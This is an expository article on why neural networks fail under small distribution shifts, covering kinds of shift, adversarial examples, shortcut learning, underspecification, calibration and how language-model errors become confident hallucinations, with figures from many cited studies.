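# Why neural networks fail under small distribution shifts, and how the failures become confident hallucinations

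## Distribution shift, confidence and text generation

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network can be accurate on new data that resemble those examples but unreliable on data that differ from them only slightly. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. An image classifier that fails under such a shift mislabels a picture. A language model, which writes text piece by piece, can fail by producing a fluent, confident falsehood, known as a hallucination.

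Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, recorded many such failures. One concerns Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model that anyone can download. They asked it who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, and over six attempts it consistently gave Scholastic Inc, the book's American publisher. They then put the question behind a few sentences in the voice of a child with a big school project who wants help with the hard parts. This time the model answered J.K. Rowling, who wrote the book and did not publish it, and it put a probability of 0.99 on the opening of that answer. (The preamble was not quite the only change: the second prompt carried one worked example of a question and answer where the first had carried three.)

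The Rowling answer is an extreme case, picked for illustration. With this model and set of questions, the researchers counted 2,767 questions whose answers went from right to wrong, after discarding doubtful ones, and 13,566 whose answers stayed right. In the settings they plotted, 10% to 40% of such errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Simhi and colleagues tested fairly small models, but the weakness is not limited to small models. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 language models sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an added passage that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. The passage cut the share of correct answers by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. On average, the models also rated the problems as easier when the passage was included.

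### Kinds of shift

Statisticians treat training data as draws from a probability distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and right answers y. That distribution factors in two ways, as p(x) · p(y | x) and as p(y) · p(x | y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes:

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. A vision model that learned from daytime images goes to work at night, an example from Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*.
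- Label shift, or prior probability shift: p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. During an epidemic a larger share of patients have flu, though flu causes the same symptoms as before.
- Concept shift: p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same. A newspaper in another city sorts the same stories differently into local and world news, as *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates it.

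Terminology varies somewhat. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept shift" mainly for the appearance of a class that was not in the training data, such as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is shown a fox.

Shift matters because of what training optimises. The procedure looks for a function f with a low average loss over n examples,

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i),$$

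where L measures how far the output is from the right answer. With enough examples, this average comes close to the loss one should expect on fresh data from the same distribution. It carries no promise about any other distribution. Covariate shift might look harmless, since the rule that links inputs to answers has not changed, and a model that had learned the rule everywhere would lose nothing. But a model may have learned it only where the examples lay, or may have learned a shortcut that works only there. Tamang and colleagues picture a classifier whose training photographs show dogs on grass and which then meets a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The Harry Potter case is a covariate shift too: the preamble alters the input and leaves the right answer alone.

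Data from the training distribution are in-distribution and data from a different one are out-of-distribution, but for a single input this is a matter of degree. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for European cars. A Chinese sign is entirely outside the range its builders planned for, while a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is nominally within that range, though the model may still fail on it. With language models, it is harder to judge how far an input is from the training data, because outsiders seldom know what the training text contained.

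### What "small" means

A shift can be small in three quite different senses, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One is distance in input space, such as a change to a few pixel values, a character or a word. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) changed the exposure of images so slightly that the originals and the copies look nearly identical. On questions that need several steps of reasoning about a picture, the final answer changed in 9.6% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and in 21.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Both models did well on the unaltered images, scoring 93.2% and 91.8% respectively, though newer models have since replaced them.

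Another is a change in the statistics of a dataset. Suppose a hospital gets 1% of its images from a new scanner. Most summary statistics barely change, and a model that fails on every new image loses at most one percentage point of accuracy, yet each of those images may be far from anything in the training data. If a camera's exposure drifts instead, each image changes too little for anyone to see, but the average brightness of the dataset changes enough for a simple statistical test to detect. Averages can hide failures in text as well. *perturber* (2026), which describes a software library for making harmless edits, lists twelve school-science questions on which a doubled space, a typo or a swapped word turned a correct choice into a wrong one, although the edit had no apparent effect on mean accuracy. These cases were selected, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

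Another kind of shift is a change that a person would think irrelevant, such as the school-project preamble. It adds 58 words to a nine-word question, which moves the prompt a long way in input space, but a human reader would skip over it. Formatting changes are similar. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That is the largest gap found, so it isn't a good guide to the typical one.

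Riddles show how much these senses can differ. In one old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor et al., 2026) changed the last word to "Monday", which removes the trick, and made similar edits to 29 other riddles. Nine language models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. A hundred people did better on the altered versions, averaging 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.8% to 30.1%, mostly because it found tricks where there were none, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%. All nine models ran without extended reasoning, so the comparison may favor the humans.

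Here the edit barely changes the text, but a reader can see that it changes the answer. The altered riddle is a rare input that closely resembles a famous one. This is still not concept shift, because the correct answer to each version has stayed the same. Memorization seems to be part of the problem. The researchers gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to complete it word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

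Brittleness means a large loss of accuracy, or a changed answer, after a change to the input that should matter little or not at all. People have to judge which changes should matter, because some small edits do change the correct answer. In the riddles, the models kept an answer they should have changed, so making a network ignore every small edit would not solve the problem.

### From scores to probabilities

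The last layer of a classifier produces one score, or logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier might score a picture 3 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for horse. The exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 23.80, gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The model's answer is "dog", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, is 0.844.

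Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. Scores of −7, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities as 3, 1 and 0, so a picture that fits none of the classes can still get a confident label. Doubling the gaps, to scores of 6, 2 and 0, raises the probability of "dog", the first class, from 0.844 to 0.980.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level. For example, of the answers to which it assigns 80% probability, 80% should be correct. Calibration depends on the data distribution, so a model can be calibrated on familiar inputs and lose that calibration under a shift. Even perfectly calibrated predictions can be uninformative, such as a forecast that gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads.

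How certain a model's wording sounds is separate from the probability it assigns to its answer. A model can write "definitely" before an answer to which it assigned a probability of 0.4. When someone asks a model how sure it is, the percentage it gives is also part of its generated text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that, across 20 settings, models stated an average confidence of 0.913 for correct answers and 0.813 for wrong ones.

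### Writing one token at a time

A language model applies the softmax to tokens, which are words or parts of words. An autoregressive model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. For an input x and an output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) gives the standard factorisation,

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

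Here x can be a prompt or a sentence to translate, and each factor is the probability of one token given x and the tokens already written. The shorthand $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position t. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 make a sequence with probability 0.684. A long answer can therefore be improbable as a whole although every token in it looked likely.

These probabilities need careful reading because they apply to tokens rather than whole answers. In another of Simhi and colleagues' cases, a model changed its answer from "hydrogen chloride" to "hydrogen gas" and gave the first token a probability of 0.98. Both answers begin with "hydrogen", so that probability alone doesn't show that the model favoured the wrong one. Repeated sampling produced answers with almost no variation in meaning, which is better evidence that it did.

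Training minimises the sum of $-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over the positions in a text, where $y_{<t}$ is always the correct preceding text. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) explains that in use, the model generates text token by token, and each prediction depends on what it has already written, right or wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A single different token can be enough to make two answers diverge. Jung and colleagues show a model writing identical text about two nearly identical robot scenes until it writes "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other, after which it predicts different actions. In the two model families they analysed, answers mostly diverged where the two most likely tokens were nearly tied. These tokens were less than 0.3 apart at 93.0% of the diverging positions and at 11.7% of the rest.

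The softmax gives every token a positive probability, and the probabilities add up to one however unusual the input is. Stopping is also a token, so *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023) defines the distribution over the vocabulary plus an end-of-sequence symbol. "I don't know" is likewise a string of tokens, which the model will produce over other strings only where training has made it likely. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) treats the decision to abstain as a choice of first token, between "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" and the openings of substantive answers. A score based on that choice disagreed with the full response in only 2.4% of test cases, mainly where the model began to answer and then abstained.

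A pretrained model may need help to start producing a don't-know token, because pretraining never rewarded that token. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) describes adding such a token and adjusting the model's scores to give it a prior probability of 0.9 before further training.

Instructing a model in the prompt not to guess does not reliably prevent it from guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

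### Hallucination and confabulation

A hallucination is fluent output that is false or has no support in the input. This definition combines two uses of the term. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to 2019 research on machine translation, where perturbing the source sentence could produce an unrelated translation. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one. With general-purpose language models, it came to mean false claims about the world.

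The same answer can count as a hallucination under one use of the word but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then tells a user who asks for his address that he is fictional and has none. The model hallucinated by the summariser's standard but not by the fact-checker's.

Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for wrong answers that express no uncertainty. They reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

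A confabulation is a hallucination in which the model fills a gap with arbitrary invented content rather than repeating a falsehood it learned. Kalai's three birthdays are a clear example. The definition follows *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), which counts an answer as a confabulation when it is wrong and depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. The paper excludes common misconceptions absorbed from training data and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. In its example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but wrong one.

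Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense. They mean an error that persists through every rewording of the question and every sampling setting, which suggests that the model lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it. If the model answers correctly under any variant, they call the error a semantic illusion. The sotorasib error, which Farquhar and colleagues called a confabulation in 2024, is a semantic illusion by this test, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. The Harry Potter answer would also be a semantic illusion, because the model names the right publisher when asked the question without the preamble. It fits Farquhar and colleagues' definition poorly, because the model gave the same wrong answer almost every time when the preamble was included.

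## Why a small change in the input can change a network's answer

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to see could switch a network's label from right to wrong. The researchers computed each change for a particular network, yet many of the changes also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different training pictures. The altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and the change itself is a worst-case perturbation. A camera is unlikely to produce such a change by accident, but adversarial examples are a useful starting point because the arithmetic behind them is simple and shows what an ordinary change would need in order to do similar harm.

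### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began with something much simpler than a network, a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs. Adding a perturbation η to the input x changes the score by the weighted sum of the perturbation:

$$w^\top (x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta.$$

Suppose each input can change by at most ε. The change that raises the score most is η = ε · sign(w), which adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. If there are n inputs and the weights have average absolute value m, the score rises by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the same.

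Suppose a score is the weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, about the number of pixels in a small grey picture, and each weight is +0.01 or −0.01. Moving one input by 0.01 changes the score by 0.0001. If all 10,000 inputs move by 0.01 in the directions that push the score the same way, the score changes by 1.0. If each moves up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is √10,000 × 0.0001, or 0.01. If the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the score also has a standard deviation of 1. So shifting every input by a hundredth of its standard deviation can move the score by a full standard deviation.

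Networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave almost like them, because engineers choose near-linear components to make training easier. If so, one can find a harmful direction by computing how the loss J changes with each input and taking only the signs:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. They tried this on handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits easy for people to read. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The same kind of network got about 1% of the unaltered digits wrong.

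In a control experiment, training on digits with random noise of the same size at every pixel barely helped, and the network still misclassified 86.2% of the worst-case digits. Training on worst-case digits brought the error rate down to 17.9%. Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so a network can learn to classify noisy digits correctly and remain vulnerable to worst-case changes.

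By 2016, the linear explanation was generally accepted, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against it by tracing how a network's output changes along the line from an input to its worst-case version. If the linear explanation were right, both ends would lie in one linear region. They lay in different regions, and the output was less linear in the worst-case direction than in a random one. Models can also be fooled without being linear. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) found that boosted decision trees, which are extremely non-linear, were even easier to fool than networks. These results leave intact the weaker claim that a function of many inputs can change a great deal when they all change slightly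 in a coordinated way. Theorists are still working on why networks have this weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that it is normal for convolutional networks, a standard design for images.

Natural shifts can fall between the random case and the worst case in the example. The random case suggests that sensor noise should do little harm, and the worst case requires someone to choose the change deliberately. But if 55% of the 10,000 inputs move in the harmful direction and 45% in the other, the score changes by 0.1, ten times the random effect. Fog or a new camera changes many pixels in a coordinated way, so a partial alignment like this is plausible. Whether it occurs depends on which input patterns the network has learned to respond to.

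### Features that work only on the training data

A network can learn a pattern that predicts the answer in its training data but not elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a shortcut if it works on new data from the training distribution but fails on data from a different one. In their toy example, a small network had to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify them by position.

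Nothing in the training pictures showed that this was a mistake. The network could sort them equally well by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. People would choose shape, but that preference comes from outside the data. The network's design also matters. A convolutional network processes every part of a picture in the same way, so it could not have sorted them by position.

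Geirhos and colleagues collected cases from real applications. One network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Image classifiers failed to recognise cows on a beach because most of the cows in their training pictures stood on grass. A network may also make the reverse error, which is closer to hallucination, and label an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". Animals take shortcuts too. Rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls were smelling the paint.

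Shortcuts explain why an everyday change can cause errors when random noise of the same size does not. Moving a cow to a beach removes exactly the pattern the network had used. Tamang and colleagues relate this to the training objective, since a model can lower its average training loss by using any correlation, stable or not. It is hard to say how well the proposed remedies work, because Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another.

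Grass and metal tokens are visible to people, but some useful patterns may not be. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that worst-case perturbations work by changing patterns that really do predict the answer but that people cannot see. They define a feature as a function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that

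$$\mathbb{E}[\, y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

for some ρ above zero. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

for some γ above zero. A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. Ordinary training makes no distinction between the two, because it rewards only usefulness.

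To test the idea, they added a small perturbation to each training picture so that an existing network put it in a different class. They then relabelled the picture with that wrong class, so a picture that everyone would recognise as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

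| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the strongest evidence. A fixed rule might relabel every dog as a cat, so a network that learned from the visible animal would call real dogs cats. The new network still got 43.7% of ordinary pictures right, so it must have learned from something in the perturbations that also occurs in unaltered pictures. The middle row is slightly weaker evidence, because a little information about the visible features can leak into randomly relabelled data.

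The experiment shows that such features exist and that networks can learn from them. It doesn't show that every worst-case perturbation uses them, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a way to construct perturbations that don't. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats perturbations that don't use these features as bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

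### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Several rules fit the stars and moons equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this is normal in machine learning. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set the initial weights, then determine which model it returns.

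Underspecification differs from the case where the wrong rule is the most accurate one on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks helped predict cancer, so the most accurate model on that data had to use them. With underspecification, a model that also works on other data may be just as accurate on the training distribution, but nothing in the training procedure favors it.

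The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. In this model, β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a daily growth rate of 0.2, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the first pair leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of under 5%. D'Amour and colleagues found fits to the same early data whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

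They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in their random seed. On the ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images gave almost no indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Thirty copies of a larger model with far more pretraining were more accurate throughout, but their spread was still 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

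Underspecification leaves much of this failure unexplained. The average copy lost 56 points on pixelated images, and the copies differed much less than that from one another. All 50 shared the main weakness, so the seed can't be its cause. But changing only the seed is a conservative test of underspecification, because it explores a small part of the range of models that would fit the data.

The consequences can be more serious in medicine. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random initialisation. Two versions had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data, but very different calibration on a fifth. A hospital using the fifth type could not have predicted this from the standard test.

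### Two ways of measuring the loss

We can't tell from these mechanisms how much accuracy a network loses in practice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues looked for the smallest natural shift they could make. They rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as possible. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from a similar period on the same website, Flickr, and paid online workers to check the labels using the original instructions. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images, and the new CIFAR-10 test set had 2,000.

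Every model did worse on the new test sets. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. On CIFAR-10 the losses ranged from 3 to 15 points. Chance can't explain drops this large, because the margin of error for 10,000 images is about one point. The newer models also kept their advantage on the new images. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with about 1.7. This is evidence against overfitting to the old test sets, which researchers had used for years to choose between designs, because overfitting should have removed most of that advantage.

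The remaining explanation was a difference between the images themselves. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder, and when they kept only the easiest candidates, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. They judged how easy an image was by the share of workers who agreed that it belonged to its class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured this agreement again and found a statistical bias in how it had been used to choose images. Correcting for the bias explained most of the 11.7-point drop they studied, leaving only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points unexplained. This well-known evidence that networks fail on nearly identical data is therefore much weaker than it first looked.

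Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the opposite approach and damaged the test images on purpose. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. The networks must not train on these corruptions. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much a network's error rate E rises above its rate on clean images, and divided this by the same rise for AlexNet. For a corruption c at severities s from 1 to 5,

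$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

The newer ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and it also made fewer errors on corrupted images. But its relative score, averaged over the 15 corruptions, was 105%, which means its accuracy fell slightly more than AlexNet's. Some larger networks lost less accuracy, including ResNeXt-101, which scored 80.1%.

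A companion benchmark used short sequences in which an image changes very slightly from frame to frame. When the image slowly changed in size, a smaller network, ResNet-18, changed its label from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time. Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested a defence against worst-case perturbations. Other researchers had already defeated this defence, but it still reduced label changes under ordinary perturbations by about 41% on a smaller version of the benchmark. The two kinds of robustness differ, but training for one can help with the other.

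### Where current models stand

ImageNet-C has become a worse test of distribution shift because newer models train on huge collections of web images, which already include blurred, noisy and compressed ones (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025, *LAION-C*). A high score may mean only that a model was trained on similar distortions. *LAION-C* tests 58 vision models on six new, stranger distortions, including one that rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures and one that covers it with geometric shapes.

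The models' scores varied widely, and most were much lower than on ImageNet-C. But the distortions were hard for people too. Li and colleagues showed the images to 19 volunteers in 11,400 laboratory trials, and the best models matched or beat the best volunteers. In earlier comparisons, people had done better than the models. So a low score on distorted images doesn't by itself show that a network recognizes images less reliably than a person, at least when the distortion is this severe.

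In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues studied six models from OpenAI and Meta that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They applied nine kinds of everyday edit, including brightness changes and JPEG compression, and found that the models were generally not robust. The edits also lowered the accuracy of classifiers that used those numbers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (November 2026) tested a modest model pretrained on a large version of ImageNet. After fine-tuning, the model reached 99.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 97.2% on images with altered contrast and 89.6% on images with speckle noise. The further the data were from the pretraining data, the more useful the network's middle layers became compared with its last one, so the middle layers still held some of the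 information that the last layer no longer offered.

Researchers have begun to run the same kind of test on multimodal models, which take both pictures and text. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts the ImageNet-C corruptions for this purpose. Size alone does not seem to make these models robust. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a large test of multimodal models on damaged images, reports that robustness does not simply follow from the number of weights, and the nearly invisible exposure changes of Jung and colleagues altered some answers from both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

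### Accuracy under shift tracks ordinary accuracy

More optimistic evidence comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), in which Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on the training distribution with its accuracy on a shifted one. The shifts included rebuilt test sets, satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. For many shifts, plotting one accuracy against the other put the models almost exactly on a line. The fit had an R² of 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test set and 0.984 for the satellite images, where 1 would be perfect. Changing the network's design, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but hardly ever off it, and older methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line.

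The line appears after a rescaling of both accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues showed how such a line can arise. In their model, two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions. The shift moves the centres of the clouds closer together or further apart by a factor α, multiplies their spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained before the shift,

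$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\, \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}).$$

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, one classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 87.5%, and a better one's falls from 99% to 94.8%. The better classifier loses less, as Recht and colleagues found on real images. The random push hardly matters because its effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Random changes cancel here as they did in the weighted sum. If an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction, the relation between accuracy before and after the shift can fail completely.

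Some natural shifts also break the linear relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumours in tissue images on data from a new hospital. Models with about 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. For CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. This rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, as their theoretical model predicts. Pretraining on other data moved models off the line in some tasks but not in others.

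Models with higher ordinary accuracy can even do worse under shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that this can happen when training data contain both wrong labels and a misleading shortcut. It happened on satellite images after the researchers added wrong labels, even though Miller and colleagues had found one of their best fits between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift on images from the same collection. Stopping training before the model fitted the wrong labels restored the usual relation. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) also reports reversals, so choosing the model with the best ordinary accuracy is a sensible default, but it can select a model that does worse under shift.

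### Brittle or only imperfect?

If accuracy under shift is mostly predictable from ordinary accuracy, a network that seems brittle may just have learned its task incompletely, and a shifted test set may contain more of the cases it never mastered. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) supports this explanation for image classifiers. It scores each test image by how confusing it is to models trained on the original data. Images with higher scores had higher error rates, and the shifted test sets contained more of them, which accounted for much of the lost accuracy.

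But images that are harder for networks aren't necessarily harder for people. Miller and colleagues note that people do about equally well on the original and rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10. They also tested networks trained on ImageNet but never on CIFAR-10. These lost less accuracy on the rebuilt set than networks trained on CIFAR-10, but they still lost some. Part of the drop therefore seems to come from fitting the peculiarities of one dataset, and part from images that are harder for networks in general.

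Tests that compare two versions of the same input better distinguish brittleness, in the sense used here, from mere imperfection. As a picture grew by a few pixels, ResNet-18 often changed its label between frames that were about equally difficult. A classifier that was only imperfect could give the same wrong label throughout. No average over a test set would show this difference.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested their 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The copies had almost the same accuracy, averaging 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Yet any two of them gave different labels to about half of the images, compared with about a quarter of the ordinary ImageNet images from the same classes. The label a copy gave to a particular ObjectNet photograph therefore depended heavily on the copy's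 random seed.

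## How confident networks are outside their training data

A wrong label does less harm if the network gives it a low probability, because a person or another program can then decide to check it. Two papers reach different but compatible results about whether networks become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, because the inputs they consider depart from the training data in different ways. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network becomes almost certain of its answer if the input moves far enough away. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) finds that networks usually drift towards a cautious default as inputs become less familiar.

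### Certainty far from the data

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we know which units in a network are on and which are off, everything else is multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within region l its class scores are linear functions plus constants:

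$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l.$$

Each class has its own row of V and its own entry in a. Convolutions, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling preserve this structure.

Now multiply an input x by a growing number t, so that it travels outwards along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, which means that the ray can't leave one and come back to it later. Since there are only finitely many, the ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the scores of classes k and j is

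$$f_k(tx) - f_j(tx) = t\,(v_k - v_j)^\top x + (a_k - a_j),$$

where $v_k$ is the row of V for class k. The class with the largest value of $v_k^\top x$ pulls ahead of every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to t, and the softmax turns an ever-growing lead into a probability that tends to 1.

The theorem of Hein and colleagues assumes that no region gives two classes identical rows. Under this assumption, for almost every x and any ε > 0, there is a t at which some class has a probability of at least 1 − ε. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the largest value, which make up a negligible share of all directions. The assumption is weak, since it is hard to see how normal training would produce identical rows.

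Suppose a network has one input, x, and two classes whose scores differ by 2x. Its confidence for positive x is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), which is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 5. If all the training data lay between −1 and 1, the network would be more confident about an input of 5 than about anything it was trained on.

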